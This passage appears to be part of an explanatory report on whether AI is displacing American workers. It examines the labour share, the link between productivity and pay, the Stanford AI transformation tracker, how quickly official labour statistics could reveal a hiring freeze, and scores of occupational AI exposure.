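When σ equals 1, the formula reduces to (1 − α) / (μ × θ). With α at 0.35 and θ at 1, raising μ from 1.10 to 1.20 lowers the labour share from 59 to 54 percent. Raising θ from 1.10 to 1.20 with μ at 1 has the same effect. The labour share alone therefore cannot show whether firms are overcharging their customers or underpaying their staff.

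Automation is also difficult to test. Karabarbounis considers technology the most plausible cause, though he acknowledges that this may not be the majority view. But he also calls improvements in capital the most "irrefutable" explanation, which he means as a criticism, because nobody observes A directly. An economist who thinks that σ is above 1 can fit the data by saying that A rose, and one who thinks that it is below 1 can fit the same data by saying that A fell.

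Between 1987–2003 and 2005–2021, the average labour share fell 11.6 percentage points in manufacturing and 14.3 in wholesale trade, compared with 6.1 in professional services and 5.1 in health care. Owners' relabelling of pay is concentrated in services, so correcting for it would probably widen the gap between the two groups. Smith and colleagues conclude that the correction leaves a larger role in the decline for manufacturing and for "superstar" firms, which are very large companies with few workers relative to their sales.

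Automation and foreign competition would both produce a large fall in manufacturing's labour share. Elsby and colleagues thought that moving labour-intensive work abroad was the leading explanation for the fall in the United States. If the simplest version of that explanation were right, labour's share should have risen in the countries that received the work, but Karabarbounis finds that it also fell in China, India and Mexico.

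Almost all of the American decline happened within industries, not through a shift towards industries where labour's share is low. This is consistent with the superstar explanation, because a dominant retailer takes sales from other retailers in the same industry. Only data on individual firms can show whether the typical firm's labour share fell or whether firms with low shares grew.

The decline of unions does not easily explain the fall in labour's share, because private-sector unions lost members fastest in the 1970s and 1980s, when the corporate labour share hardly moved. Weaker unions could still have changed how pay was divided among workers in those years. But a loss of bargaining power could explain the fall in labour's share only if it took effect after a long delay or came from something else that changed after the mid-1990s.

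## Can the pay gap or the labour share show that technology is displacing workers?

Automation can lower the labour share, but it can also put many people out of work without changing the share. The productivity-pay gap is an even less direct sign of displacement, because just over half of the gap for the median worker came from pay growing faster at the top than in the middle.

### What automation does to the labour share

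The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo treat production as a set of tasks that either workers or capital can perform. Suppose an economy produces $1,000 of output from ten tasks, with spending split equally among them. Workers perform six, so the labour share is 60 percent. Software then takes over one of the six.

| Situation | Output | Tasks workers perform | Labour share | Total pay |
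|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before automation | $1,000 | 6 of 10 | 60% | $600 |
| Software slightly cheaper than workers | $1,050 | 5 of 10 | 50% | $525 |
| Software far cheaper than workers | $1,250 | 5 of 10 | 50% | $625 |
| Far cheaper software, and a new task for workers replaces an automated one | $1,250 | 6 of 10 | 60% | $750 |

The labour share falls from 60 to 50 percent whether total pay falls to $525 or rises to $625. It returns to 60 percent when new work appears that only people can do, which Acemoglu and Restrepo call reinstatement. But the people who did the original task may still be unemployed, because the new work may need different skills or be in another city.

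How much output grows depends largely on demand. University of Chicago economist Chad Syverson, writing for the policy organisation Economic Innovation Group (2026), points out that higher productivity lowers costs and prices, so customers buy more. Employment therefore does not fall by half when productivity doubles. Industries with slow productivity growth can also hire workers who lose jobs elsewhere, as services did when manufacturing shrank. Syverson thinks the speed of change matters most. Earlier technologies of this kind added 1 to 1.5 percentage points to annual productivity growth for a decade or two, and the economy adjusted easily. An extra 5 to 10 points a year might be too fast for it to adjust.

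### The link between productivity growth and pay growth

Between 1973 and 2016, American productivity rose 75 percent, while the median worker's compensation rose 11 percent. *Productivity and Pay* (Stansbury and Summers, 2017) considers two possible explanations. Productivity growth might no longer raise ordinary workers' pay at all, or it might still raise their pay while something unrelated to productivity holds it down.

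They measured net productivity for the whole economy and compared it with three measures of hourly compensation: the median, the average, and the average for production and nonsupervisory workers. The median series starts in 1973 and the other two in 1948. They then estimated this equation:

pay growth = a + b × productivity growth + c × unemployment + d × unemployment a year earlier + error

If b is 1, an extra percentage point of productivity growth goes with an extra percentage point of pay growth, and if b is 0, the two are unrelated.

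Each variable is a three-year average. Employers change pay infrequently and may need time to tell whether higher output will last, so a comparison within a single year would miss part of the response. The equation includes unemployment because employers can offer smaller raises when more people are looking for work. Recessions can also change measured productivity, for example if firms lay off their least productive workers first.

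| Compensation | Period | Main estimate of b | Other versions with lags | Same year only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 1975–2015 | 0.73 | 0.65–1.00 | 0.33 |
| Average | 1975–2015 | 0.74 | 0.70–0.91 | 0.56 |
| Production and nonsupervisory | 1975–2015 | 0.53 | 0.44–0.59 | 0.41 |
| Average | 2000–2015 | 0.40 | 0.42–0.79 | 0.48 |

The other versions drop unemployment, add a time trend, allow a different average for each decade, or use two-, four- or five-year averages. Overall, Stansbury and Summers find that since 1973 each extra point of productivity growth went with 0.7 to 1 point of extra pay growth for the median and average worker, and 0.4 to 0.7 points for production and nonsupervisory workers. Adjusting pay by output prices, or measuring productivity for the nonfarm business sector, made little difference.

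The growth rates of pay and productivity can be strongly linked even when there is a wide gap between their levels. Suppose pay grows exactly one point a year more slowly than productivity. In one decade productivity grows 1 percent a year and pay doesn't grow at all. In the next, productivity grows 3 percent a year and pay 2 percent. After twenty years productivity is up 48 percent and pay only 22 percent, although every extra point of productivity growth brought a full extra point of pay growth. In the equation, the steady one-point difference appears in the constant, a, and doesn't affect b.

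The estimates are less precise than the summary suggests. The 95 percent confidence interval for the median worker runs from about 0.4 to just over 1, so the data are consistent with a one-for-one link and with a link half as strong. The 41 observations overlap and contain only about fourteen separate three-year periods. When Stansbury and Summers repeated the estimate across the wage distribution, b was 0.69 at the 20th percentile, 0.18 at the 30th and 0.60 at the median. These jumps have no obvious economic explanation and are probably noise. For average pay in other rich countries, b ranged from 0.20 in Japan to 1.55 in the United Kingdom.

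The direction of cause is also uncertain. Rising wages give employers a reason to buy better equipment, which would raise productivity and produce the same correlation. This uncertainty affects the estimate in the authors' VoxEU summary that median pay in 2016 would have been about 41 percent higher if productivity had kept growing at its 1949–73 rate. The estimate takes a link measured from short-term fluctuations and projects it across more than four decades.

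Michael Strain of the American Enterprise Institute relies on these results in *The Link Between Wages and Productivity Is Strong*, along with the textbook argument that a firm won't pay a worker $20 an hour to bring in $15. Strain acknowledges that Josh Bivens and Lawrence Mishel, who wrote the Economic Policy Institute's 2015 analysis, see the link differently. They had argued that faster productivity growth would not raise wages broadly without policies to reconnect it to most workers' pay. Taken literally, that is hard to reconcile with an estimate of 0.73. But they were mainly explaining why the levels of productivity and pay had diverged, and Stansbury and Summers agree that productivity growth alone may not be enough to raise living standards much.

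### Testing technology as the cause

Stansbury and Summers also tested whether technology caused the gap. If new technology lowers the labour share or makes pay more unequal, and the same technology raises productivity, the gap should widen faster when productivity grows faster. Over longer periods the opposite happened:

| Average per year | 1950–73 | 1973–96 | 1996–2003 | 2003–14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
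| Productivity growth | 2.58% | 1.16% | 2.33% | 1.15% |
| Change in labour share | 0.10% | −0.26% | 0.32% | −0.34% |
| Change in ratio of mean to median pay | no data | 0.71% | 0.39% | 0.92% |

The labour share rose during the productivity boom around 2000 and fell in the slower periods before and after it. Bivens and Mishel made a similar argument in 2017, pointing out that investment in computers and software grew rapidly in the late 1990s and early 2000s, when wages were rising at all pay levels, and more slowly in the decades when inequality widened. So both sides of the debate about the link between productivity and pay agree that technology alone is a weak explanation for the gap.

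Stansbury and Summers then used the shorter-term fluctuations, replacing pay growth in their equation with growth in either the labour share or the ratio of mean to median pay. The coefficient on productivity growth was almost exactly zero for the mean/median ratio, and −0.11 for the labour share since 1975, which is indistinguishable from zero. They also tested a theory that cheaper machinery leads firms to replace workers, which implies that the labour share should fall fastest when the relative price of investment goods falls fastest. They found no such pattern.

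The years after 2000 are an exception. With three-year averages, each extra percentage point of productivity growth was associated with the labour share falling an extra 0.43 percent a year. At the actual productivity growth of 1.3 percent a year, that would account for a fall of 0.56 percent a year, slightly more than the 0.49 percent that occurred. With five-year averages, the extra fall is only 0.07 percent a year, which would account for less than a fifth of the actual fall. The paper treats the longer averages as more reliable, because an unexpected rise in productivity lowers the labour share temporarily until employers next raise pay. The post-2000 estimate also comes from only fourteen overlapping observations.

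The test counts against theories in which bursts of innovation quickly raise productivity and widen the gap. It is much weaker against other kinds of displacement:

- **Steady pressure.** If technology reduced workers' share by the same amount every year, the effect would be in the constant and the test would miss it. Goldin and Katz's account of inequality, which Stansbury and Summers cite, has this form. Demand for skills rose at a roughly constant pace, and inequality grew because schooling stopped keeping up.
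- **Automation that saves little money.** A firm that replaces a $20-an-hour clerk with software costing $19 an hour cuts labour's share substantially but barely raises productivity.
- **Long delays.** If firms take ten years to reorganise around a technology, three-year averages won't connect the two. The authors say that their test does not apply to theories that work over longer periods.
- **Other sources of productivity growth.** Productivity also changes with management, trade and the business cycle. If automation causes only a small part of the fluctuations, its effect on the labour share would be hard to find among the rest.

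### What the two series show in 2026

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab now monitors both series for signs of AI. Its *Tracking the economic singularity* describes the Transformation Tracker, which follows twelve indicators of an AI-driven change at least as large as the Industrial Revolution but much faster. On 1 July 2026 the lab rated two indicators as strong evidence of transformation, four as mild evidence and six as neutral. One of the two strong indicators was capital's share of income, which rises when the labour share falls. Output growth, labour productivity growth and total factor productivity growth (growth in output that extra labour and capital do not explain) were all neutral. Overall, the lab sees no decisive evidence of transformation.

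The lab rates each indicator by comparing its latest one-year average with simulated averages. It first fits a straight-line trend to data that usually run from 1997 to 2019, and estimates how long departures from the trend tend to last. It then simulates many possible later paths, allowing for uncertainty about the trend. These paths fluctuate around the trend's 2010 value instead of continuing the trend. A reading at or above the 95th percentile of the simulated averages counts as strong evidence, one between the 80th and 95th as mild, and one at or below the 20th as contradictory. Other readings are neutral.

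An indicator can therefore earn a strong rating by continuing a trend that began before generative AI existed. For example, a capital share that stood at 36 percent in 2010 and rose 0.3 percentage points every year would reach 38.7 percent in 2019 and 40.5 percent in 2025. If 95 percent of the simulated readings lay below 38 percent, the share would pass that threshold by 2019, three years before the release of ChatGPT, and would keep rising at the same pace afterward. The lab chose this rule deliberately because it considers a persistent trend evidence in itself. Its note on the capital share describes a continuing historical upward trend, not an acceleration.

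The rule also produces some positive ratings by chance. An indicator that only fluctuated around its 2010 level would have a one-in-five chance of a mild or strong rating, so about two or three of the twelve would get one. Six indicators have such a rating, but three of those measure computers, software or research as a share of the country's capital, so they are not independent signs. The count also changes from month to month, and Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) gives seven neutral, three mild and two strong ratings for May.

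The neutral rating for productivity also depends on the baseline. Syverson calculates that labour productivity has grown about 2.2 percent a year since mid-2022, compared with 1.5 percent in the 2010s. The tracker's baseline also includes the boom around 2000, when growth was close to 3 percent, so 2.2 percent looks ordinary.

If AI were transforming the economy, both capital's share of income and productivity growth should rise, because output per hour increases as machines take over work. If capital's share rises while productivity growth stays ordinary, such a transformation is a poor explanation. Weaker bargaining power for workers, higher profit margins, or automation that saves money without raising productivity would explain the rise at least as well.

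### Did the changes begin before AI?

The labour share stayed between 60 and 65 percent from the Second World War until around 2001, when it began to fall, according to a speech by the Federal Reserve's Michael Barr reported in EconoTimes. In the data Phillips presents, it has mostly been between 54 and 57 percent since 2010. Most of the fall since 2000 therefore happened more than a decade before ChatGPT was released.

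The rise in productivity growth also began when AI investment was still small relative to the economy, Syverson notes, and at about the same time as a surge in new businesses and job changes during the pandemic. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), reaches the same conclusion about timing. In *Workers’ share of America’s income is at a record low* (Roytburg, 2026), Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon, attributes the gains to a decade of older automation, capital spending and restraint in hiring. Changes in who works can also raise average productivity. An Economist article in The Nightly, *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption*, points to tighter immigration policy, which removed workers from farming and construction, where output per hour is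 relatively low.

These arguments show that AI did not start either trend, but they do not rule out a later contribution, and Syverson thinks AI may be contributing now. Erik Brynjolfsson went further in a February 2026 newspaper article, arguing that the AI productivity take-off had become visible, a stronger claim than the neutral rating given by the Stanford lab he directs.

Comparing industries is a better way to look for AI's effect than watching the national total, but the results so far are inconclusive. Syverson compared each sector's contribution to productivity growth in 2019–25 with its contribution in 2007–19. Sectors that use AI more tended to have larger increases, but the relationship was weak enough to be due to chance. The main exception is retail, which uses little AI but had a large increase. Leaving it out more than doubles the correlation, though Syverson admits that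 dropping an inconvenient data point is risky. Çakır Melek and Miller (2026), in *A New U.S. Productivity Chapter*, also found faster productivity growth in industries with more AI, but AI use explained little of the national increase. Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026), in *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, found higher productivity growth in the sectors most exposed to AI, but the difference had existed for years.

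### AI activity that the accounts miss

The national accounts do not list AI separately, so economists infer its size from spending on software, computers and data centres. Much of the equipment comes from abroad. Net imports of large computers, mostly AI servers, reached an annual rate of $450 billion in the summer of 2026, up from about $50 billion a year through 2023, according to figures in Roytburg. Buying an imported server raises investment and imports by the same amount, and imports are subtracted from gross domestic product, so the total does not change. A large investment boom can therefore have little effect on measured productivity until firms use the machines.

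Firms also spend heavily on training staff and redesigning their work, and the accounts mostly treat this as an everyday cost. Syverson, Brynjolfsson and Daniel Rock call the resulting pattern the productivity J-curve. Measured productivity growth is too low while firms are making these investments and too high when the investments pay off. In this invented example, hours never change, and true output includes the redesign work:

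| | Before AI | During the redesign | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| True output | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,080 |
| Measured output | $1,000 | $950 | $1,080 |
| Total pay | $600 | $600 | $648 |
| True labour share | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Measured labour share | 60% | 63% | 60% |

Measured productivity first falls 5 percent and then jumps 14 percent, while true productivity rises 8 percent. The measured labour share rises during the redesign, which could hide displacement, and then falls even though the division of income has not changed. For earlier technologies, Syverson and his co-authors found that measured productivity could understate true productivity for well over a decade.

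Some of the delay is real rather than a fault in the statistics. If AI helps a programmer write code 10 percent faster, the firm may not produce 10 percent more, because testing or sales may be the bottleneck. In *AI, Productivity, and Work*, Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed executives, who reported larger productivity gains than the researchers could measure. The gains seemed to come mainly from new products and higher demand rather than cost cutting. If that is typical, even a clear AI productivity boom would not be good evidence of displacement. Researchers at the San Francisco Fed, quoted by Fortune (2026), think such a boom may be recognisable only in retrospect, as in the 1990s.

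### Speed, revisions and cause

Both series are quarterly, and the first estimates come out in the second month after the quarter ends, which is reasonably fast for spotting a change in the whole economy. The bigger delay comes from the time firms need to turn AI into higher output and the years of data needed to tell a new trend from a temporary fluctuation.

Revisions to the data are large compared with the changes that matter. They have already moved the labour share for the second quarter of 2026 by about half a point. Productivity figures depend on employment counts, and Fortune (2026) reported in February that the government had cut its estimate of job growth in 2025 from 584,000 to 181,000, a difference of about a quarter of a percent of all payroll jobs. If hours fell in proportion and output stayed the same, the revision would add about a quarter of a point to productivity growth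 for the year, or roughly a third of the acceleration since 2022.

An extreme case of displacement would show up in the labour share. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the AI company Anthropic's research institute, models a scenario in which AI performs almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030. The labour share falls from 60 to 45 percent, or three to four points a year, which would be distinguishable from data revisions within a few quarters. By 2030 nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed, so other statistics would also show the displacement. In the paper's modest scenario, AI adds less than half a point to economic growth and a tenth of a point to unemployment, and its effect could easily be lost in the quarterly figures.

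Smaller but serious losses would be invisible in the labour share. Suppose AI eliminates half a million junior office jobs that each cost employers $80,000 a year, and nothing offsets the loss. Employers would save $40 billion a year, about 0.13 percent of a roughly $31 trillion economy. The labour share would fall by just over a tenth of a percentage point, about a quarter of the size of an ordinary revision to the figure.

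## Which official labour-market figures would show displacement first?

Official surveys and administrative records count jobs, hires and layoffs directly, so they could show losses too small to move the labour share. If AI caused a wave of layoffs, new claims for unemployment benefits would probably rise within weeks. If employers instead stopped hiring junior staff in certain occupations, no official series would reliably show it for at least several months, and the series with the most detail on occupations would take years.

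### Six sources

The unemployment rate comes from a monthly survey of households, and payroll employment from a separate monthly survey of employers. The Job Openings and Labor Turnover Survey (JOLTS) counts vacancies, hires and departures. The Occupational Employment and Wage Statistics (OEWS) count jobs by occupation. The Quarterly Census of Employment and Wages (QCEW) counts nearly all jobs, using employers' unemployment insurance tax filings.

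| Source | Delay after the period measured | Sample or coverage | Occupations | What it misses | Displacement it can catch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit claims | Under a week | Everyone who files | Not in the weekly total | People never hired, contractors, people who don't file | Layoffs |
| Household survey | About 3 weeks | 60,000 eligible households | Yes, with few respondents in each | Small groups; the unemployment rate also omits people who have stopped looking | All forms, if large |
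| Payroll survey | About 3 weeks | 119,000 employers with 26% of jobs | None | The self-employed, new firms at first | Net job losses, shorter hours |
| JOLTS | About a month | 21,000 workplaces | None | The self-employed, the type of job | Layoffs and reduced hiring, separately |
| QCEW | 5 to 6 months | About 95% of payroll jobs | None | The self-employed, the type of job | Net job losses by industry |
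| OEWS | At least 6 months, once a year | Hundreds of thousands of employers, over three years | Detailed | Workers' ages, sudden changes | Lasting decline of an occupation |

Unemployment claims figures come out quickly because they are a by-product of paying benefits. But they cover only people who lost a job, qualify for benefits and apply. In *What can federal data collection tell policymakers and researchers about artificial intelligence*, a brief for the Washington Center for Equitable Growth, Beech (2026) points out that many independent contractors and people with no recent job are ineligible. Graduates who have never had a job are therefore missing from the figures. In some years most unemployed people did not apply.

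JOLTS is the only one of the six that separates hires from departures, so it can distinguish a hiring freeze from layoffs. However, it sorts jobs by industry, not occupation. If banks stop hiring junior analysts and take on more engineers, total hires in finance may not change. JOLTS is also a poor check on the payroll survey, because the Bureau of Labor Statistics adjusts hires and departures to bring the difference between them closer to the payroll figures, according to its *Job Openings and Labor Turnover Technical Note*. The JOLTS response rate is only 35 percent, according to the MishTalk blog post *Hoot of the Day*.

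Outsourcing can also change an industry's job count without changing the work being done. The Congressional Research Service notes that American manufacturers contracted out so much factory work to staffing firms in the 1990s that it affected whether production jobs in manufacturing appeared to rise or fall. Similarly, a bank that moved its clerks to a contractor would appear to be cutting office jobs, even if the same people did the same tasks.

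OEWS has the occupational detail that JOLTS lacks, but each estimate combines three years of responses. If an occupation with 100,000 workers lost 12,000 at once and the three years counted equally, the estimate would be 96,000 in the first year, 92,000 in the second and 88,000 in the third. New kinds of work take even longer to appear in the data. Data scientists got their own category in 2018, and the next revision of the list of occupations is due in 2028. Until then, new jobs that AI creates will mostly be counted in broad "all other" categories, while losses in established occupations such as bookkeeping will be reported separately.

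The Quarterly Census of Employment and Wages (QCEW) has almost no sampling error, but its figures for the first quarter of 2025 were not published until that September. The Census Bureau links similar wage records to workers' ages and other characteristics, with a delay of four to six months. Researchers can use these linked records to see whether a firm has stopped hiring young people, but not which jobs those people would have done.

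None of the six sources records why jobs were lost. One option is to ask employers, but their answers can be incomplete. From 2004 to 2011, the Bureau of Labor Statistics asked employers the reason for each mass layoff, and they attributed about 11,000 job losses a year to moving work abroad. Later studies linked imports from China to the loss of about 76,000 manufacturing jobs a year. The two figures measure different things, since a factory can lose customers to a foreign competitor without moving any work abroad. AI could cause losses in the same indirect way. A firm that loses business to a competitor's cheaper AI service may report only that sales were weak.

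### How precise the monthly surveys are

The household survey has the same number of eligible households as in 1981, although the population it represents has grown 61 percent. These figures come from the *Report to the Appropriations Committees on Modernizing the Current Population Survey* (2026), which the Bureau of Labor Statistics wrote for Congress. The Government Accountability Office's *Federal Statistics* (2026) found that the survey's response rate fell from 87 percent in 2015 to 69 percent in 2025.

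Each respondent now represents about 3,500 people, up from about 2,100 twenty years ago. A net change of fewer than 50 answers can move the unemployment rate by 0.1 percentage points. It now takes two months of data to establish a change of 0.18 points, up from one month twenty years ago.

In April 2025 the agency loosened its requirement for the survey's precision. The survey must now be able to detect a monthly change of 0.3 points in the unemployment rate, up from 0.2. In a labour force of 171 million, 0.3 points is about half a million people. If AI put 300,000 people out of work in a single month, the rise in the unemployment rate might be too small to distinguish from chance variation.

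The payroll survey is much more precise. There is about a 90 percent chance that sampling error in the monthly change is no more than 122,000 jobs, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. But the estimates also change as late responses and tax records arrive. GAO traces the figure for July 2023:

| Published | Estimated job growth in July 2023 |
|---|---|
| August 2023 | 187,000 |
| September 2023 | 157,000 |
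| October 2023 | 236,000 |
| February 2024 | 184,000 |
| February 2025 | 148,000 |

The last figure came out a year and a half after the first. The agency also corrects its employment count against tax records once a year. That correction lowered the count for March 2025 by 0.5 percent.

New firms cause some of these errors. The agency cannot survey businesses it does not yet know about, so it estimates the jobs added or lost through openings and closures using a model based largely on past patterns. The model is less accurate when conditions change suddenly. If AI allowed start-ups to operate with far fewer staff, the model could keep overestimating job growth until tax records corrected the figures. The agency changed the model in February 2026 to reduce such errors.

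Employers' response rate fell from 62 to 42 percent over the decade to 2025. A low response rate makes estimates less precise, but it biases them only if the employers or households that answer differ from those that don't. The Bureau of Labor Statistics says response rates are not a good guide to this bias. The studies GAO reviewed found little bias in the unemployment rate, but they did not cover the years after 2021. The Bureau had not published its own assessments of bias in the payroll survey when GAO reported in June 2026.

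### The figures for November 2026

American employers cut 6,000 jobs in November 2026, and the government lowered its estimates for September and October by a combined 78,000, according to PBS News' *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026). Forecasters had expected a gain of 90,000. Yet unemployment fell from 4.1 to 4.0 percent, and new benefit claims in Thanksgiving week fell to 181,000, the lowest since 1969, according to Marketplace's *What to make of recent unemployment data* (2026).

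Part of the contradiction may be noise. The payroll figure has a margin of error of 122,000 either way, so the actual change could have been anything from a loss of 128,000 to a gain of 116,000, a range that includes the forecast. The fall in unemployment was also too small to confirm from one month's data.

The other part is slow growth in the labour force, everyone who has a job or is looking for one. Berger (2026), in *BLS Jobs Report Recap (November)*, puts its growth over the past year at 337,000, compared with more than a million the year before. At the recent pace, employment has to grow by only about 27,000 a month to keep unemployment at 4 percent, compared with more than 80,000 at the earlier pace. Payrolls grew by an average of 47,000 a month in the three months to November, so one would expect unemployment to fall gradually.

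Some reports, including Rainey's *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (2026), instead say that the labour force shrank by a million over the year. The published totals do show that decline, but the Bureau of Labor Statistics adopts new population estimates each January without revising earlier months, so a comparison that crosses January mixes two sets of estimates. Berger's figure is better for now because it uses an experimental series from the agency that removes this break, although the next population estimates could change it.

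In November alone, the labour force shrank by 178,000 in the published data. The number of unemployed people fell by about 200,000, so the number with jobs barely changed. Rainey describes this as unemployment falling for the wrong reason. Berger thinks it is a mistake to dismiss the improvement, and that several months' data together show a slowly improving job market. Using several months is safer, because a change in employment in the household survey has to be about 650,000 to rule out chance.

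### Low hiring and low layoffs

Employment stays flat when hires and departures are equal, whether both are high or both are low. In 2026 both have been low. *White-collar opportunities drive job openings* (Irwin, 2026) reports that employers hired 3.4 percent of their workforce in October and laid off or discharged 1 percent, which is close to a record low. When layoffs are this low, few people file unemployment claims, even if hiring is weak.

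The holiday probably lowered the 181,000 figure somewhat, but claims had been falling all year and were 200,000 in early November, compared with 228,000 a year earlier. This is strong evidence that AI had not caused a large wave of layoffs by late 2026, though it provides almost no information about jobs that employers never filled.

The JOLTS figures for October are some evidence against a general retreat from office hiring. Vacancies rose by 162,000 in finance and insurance and by 108,000 in professional and business services, which Irwin counts among the industries most vulnerable to AI. But vacancies do not always lead to hires, the increases cover only one month, and JOLTS does not show whether any of the posts were junior.

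*The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that economists at Goldman Sachs expect AI displacement to have a larger effect after 2027 and think a recession may reveal it. They note that the share of Americans in routine jobs, such as clerks and machine operators, fell in steps during the recessions of the early 1980s, 2001, 2008 and 2020, and did not recover. If AI follows this pattern, jobless claims and unemployment will rise most during recessions, when the effects of AI are hardest to separate from those of the downturn.

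### Why the median duration of unemployment can mislead

In November, the median unemployed person had been looking for work for 12.2 weeks, the longest in five years. The share of unemployed people who had been looking for at least 27 weeks reached 28.0 percent, the highest since December 2021. Both figures suggest that jobs are getting harder to find, but they can also rise when fewer people lose their jobs.

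Suppose seven people have been out of work for 2, 3, 5, 8, 16, 26 and 40 weeks. The median is 8 weeks. If the two most recently laid off had kept their jobs, the median of the other five would be 16 weeks, even though none of them had been out of work any longer.

Berger finds that something similar happened over the past year. Almost all of the fall in unemployment was among people who had been out of work for 14 weeks or less, while the number out of work for longer hardly changed. The rise in the median therefore doesn't mean the market got worse. But weak hiring would produce the same pattern, so it isn't entirely good news. The number of long-term unemployed people is a better guide than their share or the median.

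### A hiring freeze, month by month

Suppose finance, consulting and software firms normally hire 100,000 graduates each summer, half in early June and half in early July. One January, they decide that AI can do the junior work and cancel the whole intake, but lay nobody off. Of the graduates they would have hired, 40,000 take other jobs, such as bar work, 40,000 look for work without finding it, and 20,000 return to university or stop looking. Half of each group would have started in June and half in July.

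| When the figures come out | What they show, compared with a normal year |
|---|---|
| January to June | No change in any official series |
| Early July | Payrolls for June are 30,000 lower and unemployment is 0.01 points higher |
| Early August | Payrolls for July are 60,000 lower and unemployment is 0.02 points higher; JOLTS hires for June are 30,000 lower |
| Early September | JOLTS hires for July are 30,000 lower |
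| December | QCEW shows about 50,000 fewer jobs in these industries in June |
| The following March | QCEW shows about 100,000 fewer jobs in these industries in July |
| The following year, at the earliest | OEWS starts to show fewer people in the affected occupations |
| About two years after that | OEWS shows the full effect |

The JOLTS vacancy figures would probably miss a freeze on graduate hiring. The survey counts a job as open only if it could start within 30 days, and it excludes jobs that employers have filled but whose new hires have not yet started. Firms that recruit graduates months ahead may therefore report no vacancies for them even in a normal year, so cancelling the intake would not lower the count.

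Claims would also stay flat, because nobody would have lost a job. If the same firms had instead dismissed 100,000 experienced staff over four weeks, and half had filed for benefits, claims would have risen by 12,500 a week, or about 6 percent. That is slightly more than the 9,000 increase in the first week of November, but the four-week average would probably show it within about a month.

The payroll survey could show the freeze in July because its figures are seasonally adjusted. Statisticians expect these industries to grow each June and subtract the usual increase, so a missing intake looks like a loss of jobs even though nobody left. But the loss of 30,000 is only a quarter of the survey's margin of error. The industry figures would help a little, since the missing jobs are concentrated in a few industries, but these figures also vary a good deal. Professional and business services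 added 70,000 jobs in October 2026, after averaging 15,000 a month over the previous year, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. An analyst who saw one or two weak summer months would have little reason to suspect AI.

In JOLTS, 30,000 missing hires would be well under 1 percent of the monthly total of more than 5 million. The national hires rate would probably not change when rounded to one decimal place. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Job Openings and Labor Turnover* (2026) for July came out on 1 September, so figures for both months of the missing intake would be available about eight months after the firms' decision.

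The 40,000 graduates looking for work would amount to about 11 respondents in the household survey. They would also be hard to detect in the survey's count of new entrants, unemployed people who have never worked before, which rose by 116,000 in September 2026 and fell by 40,000 in October without any such freeze. Graduates who had held student jobs might not be counted as new entrants. The median duration of unemployment would at first fall slightly, because the graduates would have just started looking.

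The first convincing sign would therefore come from the QCEW in December, eleven months after the decision. It would show that the affected industries had employed fewer people than usual in June, but not that the missing workers were graduates. Anyone with access to the linked wage records could find that out at around the same time. OEWS would eventually identify the occupations. If these employed 2 million people in total, the freeze would reduce their employment by 5 percent, but the first estimate after the freeze might show a fall of less than 2 percent.

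If the freeze lasted several years, the monthly figures could become even less informative. Statisticians update their seasonal adjustments using recent data, so they would gradually stop expecting a summer intake. The monthly change would then look normal again, although the total number of jobs would stay lower.

Shorter hours would be no easier to detect. The number of people working part time for economic reasons rose by 339,000 in October 2026, as more workers cited slack work or business conditions, but fell back to about its September level in November. If AI had caused a rise of that size, the first month's figures would have looked the same.

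### Speed and occupational detail

Unemployment claims are fast and give a fairly clear signal of layoffs. The payroll survey and JOLTS are almost as fast, but neither breaks jobs down by occupation. OEWS has occupational detail but responds too slowly to serve as a warning. The household survey is the only one of the six that reports employment by both occupation and age every month, so in principle it could be fast and specific.

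The survey's sample is too small for this. The 100,000 missing jobs in the example correspond to about 29 respondents nationwide, or one or two per occupation if the jobs were spread across twenty occupations. Researchers can combine several months of data to get larger groups, but they have to wait for those months to pass. The extra months also add less information than new respondents would, because the survey interviews the same households in several months, and someone who was unemployed in June is quite likely to be unemployed in July.

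## Are workers in AI-exposed jobs losing ground?

Workers aged 22 to 25 in the U.S. occupations most exposed to AI have lost ground since late 2022, while older workers in the same occupations have not, according to records from the country's largest payroll company. The records cover millions of people, so they can show changes among young workers that the government's household survey is too small to detect. Economists still disagree about how large the decline is across the economy and how much of it AI caused.

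Most researchers score each occupation for AI exposure, sort occupations into five groups from least to most exposed, and compare how employment in each group has changed since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. If employment grew 10 percent in the less exposed occupations and 4 percent in the more exposed ones, the estimated effect of exposure is a six-percentage-point reduction in growth. This estimate assumes that employment in both groups would otherwise have grown at the same rate.

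Many studies also compare younger with older workers. If customers wanted less accounting, 45-year-old accountants should lose work as well as 23-year-olds, so a fall in employment only among the young suggests a different cause. That cause need not be AI, because slower hiring for any reason hurts people who are starting out more than people who already have jobs.

### How researchers score occupations

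A widely used score, published by Eloundou and colleagues in 2024, measures which of each occupation's tasks a language model could take over, as rated by OpenAI's GPT-4. Scores of actual use mostly come from the Anthropic Economic Index, which matches conversations with Anthropic's model, Claude, to the same tasks. The index also separates automation, where a person hands a whole task to the AI, from augmentation, where they work on it together.

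Massenkoff and McCrory, in a 2026 report for Anthropic, combined the two approaches into a score called observed exposure. According to *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?* (Meng and Chen, 2026), the score gives full weight to tasks that people automate, half weight to tasks where AI assists, and zero weight to tasks that AI cannot do, then divides the sum by the occupation's total task time.

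An invented example with two occupations, each made up of ten equally long tasks, shows how the rankings can differ:

| | Records clerk | Programmer |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks AI could do | 8 | 6 |
| Tasks people automate with AI | 1 | 2 |
| Tasks people do together with AI | 0 | 3 |
| Theoretical exposure | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Observed exposure | 0.10 | 0.35 |
| Automation as a share of AI use | 100% | 40% |

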